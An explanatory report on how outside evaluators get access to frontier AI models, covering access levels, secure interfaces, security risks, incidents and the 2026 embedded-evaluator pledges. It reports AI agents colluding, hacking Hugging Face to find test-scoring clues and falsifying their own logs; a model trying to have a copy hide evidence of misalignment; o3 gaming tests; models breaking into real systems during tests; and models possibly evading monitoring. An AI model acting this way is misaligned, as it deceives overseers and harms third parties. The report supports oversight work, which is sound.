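The objection is a better argument against relying on white-box results than against allowing the access, because evaluators can't improve methods for frontier models without trying them on those models. If a developer can provide only part of the access evaluators ask for, it should start with helpful-only versions and raw reasoning, because both have already changed evaluators' conclusions. Access to internal activity becomes more important when a safety claim depends on the model not having recognised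 that it was being tested.

### Information about training and deployment

Some of the most useful access is to information about the model, such as code, training methods, documentation and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box access." If evaluators know what the company has already tested, they can concentrate on what it missed. Working code also saves time, since finding good settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months.

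How a company deploys a model can change what a test result means. A chatbot might fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge, or because the developer told it not to in its standing instructions (the system prompt). Evaluators who can read the system prompt have a better chance of telling which.

Incident records can reveal behaviour that evaluators didn't see in their own tests. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI told METR about incidents its monitoring had found inside the company. In some, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured, because OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour and so, METR thought, would probably also detect something worse.

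METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to evade the monitoring. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether the monitoring still works, since testing a model shortly before release can't show this.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that information about a model and access to it don't appear to be substitutes. For example, evaluators with black-box access would struggle to find a hidden backdoor even if they had the full training data. Goyal and colleagues studied a different trade, of access for queries and computing power, and found that it worked for some tasks but not others.

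### The three Access Levels

Companies and evaluators often describe access vaguely, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels. The levels are an interpretation of the "appropriate" access mentioned in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They describe what an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which rate an audit. Each level includes everything in the one before.

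| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and the ability to switch classifiers off | System prompt, topics included in or left out of training, the company's statements about its own tests, and how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
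| AL2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, and the settings and tools used in the product | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Internal activity, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to classifiers | Detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

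Charnock and colleagues count checkpoints, helpful-only versions and chains of thought as black-box access (AL1), because evaluators still see only text. Ordinary customers get none of these, so even AL1 gives evaluators much more than a paid account does. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for frontier companies, since developers can control most of the security risks with existing methods.

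The levels are useful for asking precise questions, but a single label can hide a serious weakness. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this standard, their access would have fallen short of AL1, however much of the model they could see. A short deadline also makes other access less useful, because evaluators have no time to read long documents, design new tests or repeat a test that went wrong. Companies' reports would be clearer if they covered model access, information and time separately. Charnock and colleagues relied on public reports, so some evaluators may have received more than those reports showed.

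### When evaluators get access

The final checkpoint is the best guide to what customers will use. But if evaluators first see it a few days before release, they have little time to investigate anything strange, and the company has little time to fix it.

Access to earlier checkpoints gives evaluators more time for testing. It also lets them compare checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, or whether it seemed to vanish after safety training. But a model can change a great deal in the last 20 business days before release, so results from an early version may not apply to the final one. Developers could give evaluators early access for the slow tests and let them repeat the quick ones on the final checkpoint.

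A developer may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment is inadequate because models can be dangerous before then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than evaluators had received in previous projects. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concluded that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model when it is released.

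Access to internal systems has also produced findings that no test of a public model could have. In March 2026, a METR employee reported finding several new weaknesses after spending three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported new weaknesses after a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

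### The Hugging Face incident

Some questions arise only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these then attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

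Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

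On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI for an inquiry into this one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could see, which was less than METR's proposal had called for.

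| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Running the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Full transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
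| Training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

The raw reasoning was essential to the findings. It showed that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined partly because they were inclined to help other agents. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the record show a false command or result. Every case of tampering the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Future investigators may therefore need a second source to check an agent's logs against.

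Wijk and colleagues could check their transcripts against the agents' messages, although these also came from OpenAI. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. This check gave them some protection against selective evidence. OpenAI supplied this larger set of transcripts for their third visit. On the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators substantially revised their account after each later visit.

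The three evaluators had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. They found mistakes in Sol's work and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They saw no case of Sol lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company might have been more independent, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

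The terms limited the inquiry more than the shortage of time did. The investigators had seven agreed questions, six similar to those in METR's proposal and one that OpenAI had requested. They could ask which models were involved, what the agents did and how they reasoned. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, but that was also out of scope. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims.

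Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders early and said the exercise set an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was less impressed, and wanted outside investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

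The comparison is a good one because crash investigators look for causes to prevent the same accident from happening again. The OpenAI inquiry produced a detailed account of what the agents did and the reasons they gave. But without access to the main model or information about its training, the investigators couldn't determine where the behaviour came from or whether later models would share it.

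Better access after an incident also depends on what the developer recorded beforehand. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and provide them to investigators on request. OpenAI's transcripts didn't include the time of each action, and some records of activity were lost when the agents' computing environments reset. The investigators reconstructed approximate times but had to work without the lost records.

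## How can access be given without exposing weights and secrets?

A developer willing to give outsiders deeper access may still fear losing control of its model. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Most proposals for deeper access therefore keep the weights on machines the developer controls and let researchers work with them there.

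### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named this approach, which limits how people can use a model and tries to stop them from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. Shevlane wrote mainly about releasing AI safely to customers, but he also suggested that a developer could run a researcher's tool on a model and return the results. He considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. This objection is particularly strong for safety research, because a company would decide who may look for its faults.

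Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find the least access that each kind of safety research needs. They recorded the access used in 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Research area | Aim | Access it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (19 papers) | Make models act as users want | Several kinds of fine-tuning, sets of related models, and details of design and training |
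| Evaluation (15 papers) | Measure abilities and safety | Many automated queries and sets of related models, plus training details to explain the results |
| Interpretability (25 papers) | Explain how a model works inside | Reading and changing the weights and internal activity |
| Robustness (7 papers) | Make models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Fine-tuning, output probabilities and gradients |

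None of the 44 papers on alignment and interpretability relied on a company's interface alone. The researchers used either their own organisation's models or models with public weights. The sample is biased because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. Published papers also leave out the projects that researchers gave up for lack of access, but seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued.

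Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research interface with five features beyond ordinary queries: information about each model, output probabilities, fine-tuning, sets of related models, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat experiments. Information about a model matters because explanations of its behaviour can depend on how it was trained. One researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed a particular training method, then learned from several sources that the developer had not used it, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations.

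More sensitive access would go only to researchers who had earned more trust, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide each case. This would partly answer the objection about power, as long as the company did not choose the board.

### Interfaces that return more than text

Bucknall and Trager left access to a model's internal activity out of their recommended interface. They thought the methods that use it were immature, and they warned that someone with comprehensive access to this activity could work out the model's approximate weights without much difficulty.

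Simple algebra explains why. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. If x is the list that goes in, W is the grid and y is the list that comes out, then

y = Wx

Anyone who sees enough pairs of a grid's input x and output y can solve for its weights W. A grid that takes in 10,000 numbers would require about 10,000 sufficiently varied pairs. A model produces a new pair for every word fragment it reads, so a few long essays could in principle expose the grid. An interface that returns internal activity must therefore restrict which parts of the model researchers see and how much data they can collect.

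Output probabilities reveal less, but Charnock and colleagues cite work that used them to deduce details such as a model's size. A developer can reduce the leak by returning probabilities for only the few most likely words, or only for words the researcher names in advance. The second option would still let researchers search for rare answers, since they already know which answer to look for.

With a fine-tuning interface, the researcher uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the researcher queries that copy without receiving the weights. The developer sees the examples, which might reveal the purpose of a test, and the researcher may end up with access to a model that has lost its safeguards. But because the copy runs on the developer's machines, the developer can monitor it and switch it off.

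Companies already sold fine-tuning to customers in 2023, which made it the easiest of these features to extend to researchers. However, the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained that they didn't know what the training procedure did. A safeguard that survives a weak procedure might not survive a stronger one, so researchers need those details to interpret the result.

The main costs of a research interface are computing power and security work. Bucknall and Trager thought the interface might need to be separate from the commercial one, since extra security checks could slow the service for paying customers.

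### Running a researcher's code beside the weights

Researchers often need the result of a calculation on a model's internal activity rather than the activity itself. Suppose a team wants to know whether a small detector can recognise lies from that activity. The team could develop its program on a public model, then send the code to the developer, whose staff would check it and run it on the closed model. The program would train and test the detector there, and the team would receive only its accuracy score. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers can train a detector like this without seeing the activity it learns from. Researchers can also switch off part of a model to see what changes without knowing what that part contained.

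A malicious program could hide stolen weights in its results, so the developer needs to limit how much data researchers can export. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If researchers could export only one gigabyte a day, copying it would take about five and a half years. Such a cap protects well against wholesale theft, but it does little to protect secrets that fit on one page, such as the model's design. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map where a model handles certain information without learning the underlying values. Another replied that any such arrangement would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

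Remote execution suits experiments that researchers can plan in advance, but it is awkward for exploratory work, where they choose each experiment based on the last result. A day's wait for approval would be a serious obstacle to such work. An interpretability researcher told Bucknall and Trager that the field still needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way".

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers run experiments remotely on models with public weights. They write an experiment using a programming library called NNsight, and the service runs it on shared machines and returns the internal values they asked for. This helps universities because most academic teams can't run the largest models themselves. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has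 405 billion weights and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But the service has no secret weights to protect, so its success is evidence that remote experiments are practical, not that they are safe for a closed model.

In 2023, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, proposed a way to audit closed systems. The developer would give auditors mock pieces of the system and its data, the auditors would use these to write their code, and the developer would run the code on the real system. Auditors would still have to trust that the developer had run their code on the right model and returned the true result.

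### Hardware that protects both sides

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data and programs even from the machine's operator. It can also produce a signed record of which program it is running. An evaluator could load secret test questions into an enclave and a developer could load its model. The program would release only a score, so the evaluator would not see the weights and the developer would not see the questions. This would solve a problem with the search tools discussed earlier, which could reveal an evaluator's test questions to the developer.

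OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of a secret one. The trial demonstrated the procedure without risking anything valuable, but a frontier model is far larger and runs across many chips, all of which would need protection.

Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently before companies can rely on them. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way for a developer to prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. These proofs could reduce the need to trust either the developer or the hardware, but they are also inefficient at large calculations.

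Even a perfect enclave would prove only that a certain program tested a certain model. The evaluator would have to separately confirm that the developer sells or uses the same model. Enclaves are also a poor fit for investigations in which people need to read transcripts and follow up on anything strange, because enclaves are designed to prevent such open-ended inspection.

### Rooms on the developer's premises

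The oldest method is to let people view material without taking it away. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely provide on-site rooms for reviewing documents, escort visitors, and check their backgrounds. A developer could also issue accounts that expire automatically, log every file visitors open, and ban outside devices from wireless networks.

Visitors can see far more this way than through an interface, and can ask the staff what it means. The method works for documents, incident records and internal activity. Visitors could still pass on what they remember. Charnock and colleagues are particularly concerned that evaluators who work for several companies might do so unintentionally.

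The visits also take staff time on both sides, and a company may have nobody experienced in running them. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. METR and Redwood Research have already read sensitive transcripts inside OpenAI's offices, as the Hugging Face inquiry showed, though their published account does not describe a sealed room of the kind used in other industries.

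### The RUSI taskforce's map of risks

A developer choosing among these methods needs to know which kinds of access are most dangerous. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, convened a taskforce on this question with funding from Google. Hurel and colleagues based the taskforce's May 2026 report on three workshops in late 2025 and on consultations. In all, 39 experts took part, including some from frontier AI companies.

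The paper identifies seven security risks, plus "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. It rates each one for eight kinds of access. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Getting around the safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
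| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, getting around the safeguards, weaponisation, access that continues after it should have ended |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that continues after it should have ended |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that continues after it should have ended |

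The ability to change a model's internals ranked as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Queries and test results were among the safest, but even queries carry some risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. A developer that allows outsiders only ordinary queries therefore still faces the risk of copying, which any customer could attempt.

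Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are expert judgments, and few of their real-world examples involve evaluators. One example is a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, and another is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The examples show that the risks exist in the industry, but they can't show how much outside evaluation adds to them.

For each risk, the taskforce listed technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, for example, it recommended secure enclaves, logs of evaluators' sessions and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls and would share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators. The list has no separate entry for tampering, although it includes isolated environments for fine-tuning. Developers will want more detail on tampering before they let outsiders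 change a model.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that companies, evaluators and governments agree on what to call each level of access. It also recommends that they develop common standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, with help from cybersecurity specialists, and share information about security incidents so that evidence can replace some of the guesswork in the ratings. RUSI's summary of the paper puts another recommendation first, that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

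Developers and evaluators may disagree about what an access level includes. Hurel and colleagues adopted the three Access Levels from Charnock and colleagues, but moved raw chains of thought and system prompts from AL1 to AL2. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore mean to include these materials or to withhold them, so an agreement should name the level and list what the evaluator will receive.

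### Evaluators as a security risk

An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them. METR's rules for preventing this are unusually public. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

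Some of the rules deal with less obvious leaks. A calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. An employee who confirms that METR has no access to one model may reveal by elimination that it has access to another. A bet on a public forecasting site can reveal inside knowledge. METR also tells staff not to make sweeping comparisons between companies, such as saying that no developer is close to a certain ability, except in official statements. This protects developers' secrets, but it also means some of the best-informed people in the field must be careful about what they say in public.

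METR had also earned SOC 2 Type I, a standard security certification that covers the design of an organisation's controls at a particular time. Within three months of publishing its policy, METR had two security incidents, which it described that August in *Update on Security at METR* (2026).

In March, a researcher set up AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal the key it used to reach a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests involve heavy use and many error messages. The developer had also given METR the computing for free, so there was no bill showing the extra use and no spending limit on the key.

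The key gave access only to models that were already public, because METR had not given this researcher access to anything sensitive. The internal barriers therefore worked. But the February policy had described strict controls on METR's own computers, and the attack began on a machine those controls did not cover. Automatically expiring keys, which the RUSI taskforce recommended, might have ended the theft sooner.

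The May incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through a public website. A bug could have let an attacker read unpublished test results, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had stored there by mistake. METR took the website's query tool offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

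An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added alerts for unusual use of keys.

METR called both incidents near misses. They give developers a reason to check an evaluator's security before sharing secrets, but only a weak reason to refuse access. Neither incident exposed weights, which METR did not hold, and as far as METR could tell, the attackers obtained no sensitive information. The RUSI taskforce wanted organisations to share incident reports like METR's. If developers withdrew access in response to such reports, other evaluators would learn not to disclose their own incidents.

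Poor security at an evaluator can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they had no access. Martin reported in August that Irregular refused to tell him whether other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Willison (2026) later shared news that Google had confirmed similar break-ins by its Gemini model during a test Irregular ran in May.

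Evaluators ask developers to disclose incidents promptly and should accept the same duty. An agreement could require an evaluator to notify every client that might share a flaw and any organisation its tests have harmed.

### What developers have adopted

So far, developers have mostly chosen methods that require little new technology. A few evaluators now routinely test models before release through a special interface. METR's *Updates* include summaries of such tests for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. On-site work has grown quickly since the spring, from three-week exercises to the embedded teams that companies announced in the autumn.

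Remote execution is an established service only for models whose weights are public. Secure enclaves have been tried with a stand-in model, and zero-knowledge proofs remain a proposal for models of this size. Companies sell parts of Bucknall and Trager's research interface, such as fine-tuning, as ordinary products. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still described structured access for evaluators as a proposal from researchers, and in May the RUSI taskforce found no shared international standard for granting access.

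Companies have good reason to prefer visitors to enclaves. A company can vet three people and give them desks within weeks, whereas protecting a frontier model inside special hardware is a major engineering project. Visitors can also follow up on unexpected findings, which makes on-site work better for the most serious questions. But no company will give desks to hundreds of university researchers. Research interfaces and remote execution could serve many more of them while requiring less trust in each person. Developers have done much less to provide these forms of access.

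## What have companies promised outside evaluators, and what have they delivered?

Outside evaluators now have desks at Anthropic and OpenAI because the two companies' chief executives promised in September 2026 to let them in. AI companies had already been making promises about outside testing for three years, but most were so vague that a company could keep them while showing outsiders very little.

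### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example through prizes or bounties. The commitments did not specify who the external testers would be, how long they would have or which version of a model they would test, so a company could have claimed to comply after hiring a few contractors for an afternoon.

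Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", including those of independent evaluators and their home governments. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing the risks of their AI systems. This second promise was weak but useful, because a company that used no outsiders would have to say so.

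Developers kept the flexible wording when they wrote safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

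Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies that had made them on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

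A low score could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did. This limits what the scores show about weight security, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences. The problem is smaller for outside testing, because a company can reveal that an evaluator had three weeks with a particular checkpoint without helping a thief or a rival. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

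The companies' frameworks also scored poorly. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from practice in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The grades measure only what companies wrote down, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score.

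### What evaluators received before the new pledges

Companies have let outsiders test their models. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

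The survey answer did not show how rushed the work had been. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR complained of having relatively little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, compared with its earlier work on o1. METR thought the models would probably have scored higher if it had put more effort into eliciting their abilities. It also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, which is a reason to allow more time for testing. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

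Under voluntary arrangements, government testers also depend on what a company sends them and when. The UK's AI Security Institute was as short of time as Apollo when it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

The choice of model versions offered to evaluators improved more than the timetable. In November 2025, OpenAI's policy was to give assessors models intended for the public by default, and deeper access when an evaluation required it. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, which let them investigate dangers that OpenAI's standard tests might have left out. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

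OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to criticise its method for testing whether a malicious user could fine-tune its gpt-oss models into a serious biological or cyber threat. OpenAI ran the test itself, before releasing the models' weights, because few outside groups had the equipment to do so. Over several weeks, it gave the reviewers transcripts and details of the training. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final procedure, and it published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Readers could then see what difference the reviewers had made, which is rarely possible with a summary in a system card.

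By June 2026, some of this had become routine. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide for third-party assessors on setting up the software that turns the model into a coding agent. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had used for its *Frontier Risk Report*. A setup guide is a modest disclosure, but it can save evaluators days of work and keep them from underestimating a model because they configured it badly.

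All these evaluators were still studying a model from outside the company. Apollo Research objected that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, evaluators might need to know whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs, or how staff respond to an alarm, and they can't learn either by testing a checkpoint.

Before September 2026, outsiders had examined a frontier developer from the inside only twice, in METR's March exercise at Anthropic and in the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues count these as the first embedded assessments and consider both valuable but very limited, because each involved few people, lasted a short time and covered a narrow part of the company's activity.

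### The September 2026 pledges

The attack on Hugging Face made it much harder for companies to argue that they could be trusted to check themselves. Its details became public over the summer, and from late August the press reported another case every week or two of AI agents exceeding their instructions. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as a first step.

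Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which he considered essential for verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft then indicated general support for the idea, according to Charnock and colleagues. The AI Evaluator Forum also listed a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the companies' calls for embedded evaluators, but it listed none from Meta.

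These statements differ in how much they commit each company to do. Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, and "unilaterally" means that Anthropic would go ahead even if its rivals did not. Altman also made a definite promise about OpenAI, but was less clear about how long the access would last. Charnock and colleagues report only that Musk and Nadella supported the general approach, and that support does not oblige either man's company to admit an evaluator by any particular date.

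"Employee-like" is also vague, because a senior safety researcher can read far more of a company's files than a salesperson can. Charnock and colleagues suggest a workable definition: the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also say evaluators should get anything else they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

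Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much easier to do than to provide the employee-like access Altman promised, because a company could partner with an evaluator by giving it a finished model and a week to test it, as companies had been doing for years. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling the Accord.

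OpenAI described its plans in more detail on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the document contained four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. The first area was the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or letting staff use it. OpenAI wants each case to consist of specific claims that evidence can test, and to state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

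OpenAI proposed to divide a safety case among several assessors according to their expertise. The assessors would ask whether the evidence supported the claims, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the document, and whether training rewarded the model for deception or for getting around restrictions. Outsiders could not have answered these questions from a system card.

For the second area, the safeguards on its models, OpenAI proposed only grey-box access. Assessors would try to break the safeguards to see whether they prevented dangerous help with biology and hacking. Grey-box access may well be enough for that. But ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI was already writing about the access each task required rather than the access an employee has.

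### Five conditions for credible embedding

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators, wanted all frontier companies to take part. They set five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence.** The company must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
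2. **A range of views.** A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, with only narrow and temporary redactions. They should also have direct contact with the company's board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should not have to fear a lawsuit or a loss of funding because its findings embarrass the company.
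5. **Access.** Evaluators should have what the company's senior risk assessors have, including the same systems, data, tools and rooms, and private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to keep its access, so it has a reason to soften a report even if no one asks it to. The letter calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but few evaluators can count on that while the arrangements remain voluntary.

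The letter ties evaluators' access to the purpose of the evaluation, so an organisation studying biological risks would not automatically be able to read the company's sales forecasts. A company could limit a project's subject and still meet the fifth condition, as long as evaluators could look freely within that subject. The signatories also recognised that embedding can't replace public transparency or access for other researchers.

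Apollo Research warned at the end of the month that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions. The letter deals mostly with access. Evaluators are partly responsible for their own resources, and ignored findings are harder to prevent by contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for responding to each report, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt and its progress on them. They would send serious disputes to the board or a similar body.

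### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR sent six people, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team's access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

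This comes close to the open letter's fifth condition, because it compares evaluators with the right group of employees and treats conversation as normal. The team's remit is also broad. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can require redactions but not veto publication.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits as far as daily access goes. Charnock and colleagues mention similar on-site inspection of nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and drug factories. But bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are there by law, and a bank cannot remove its examiners if the relationship deteriorates, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

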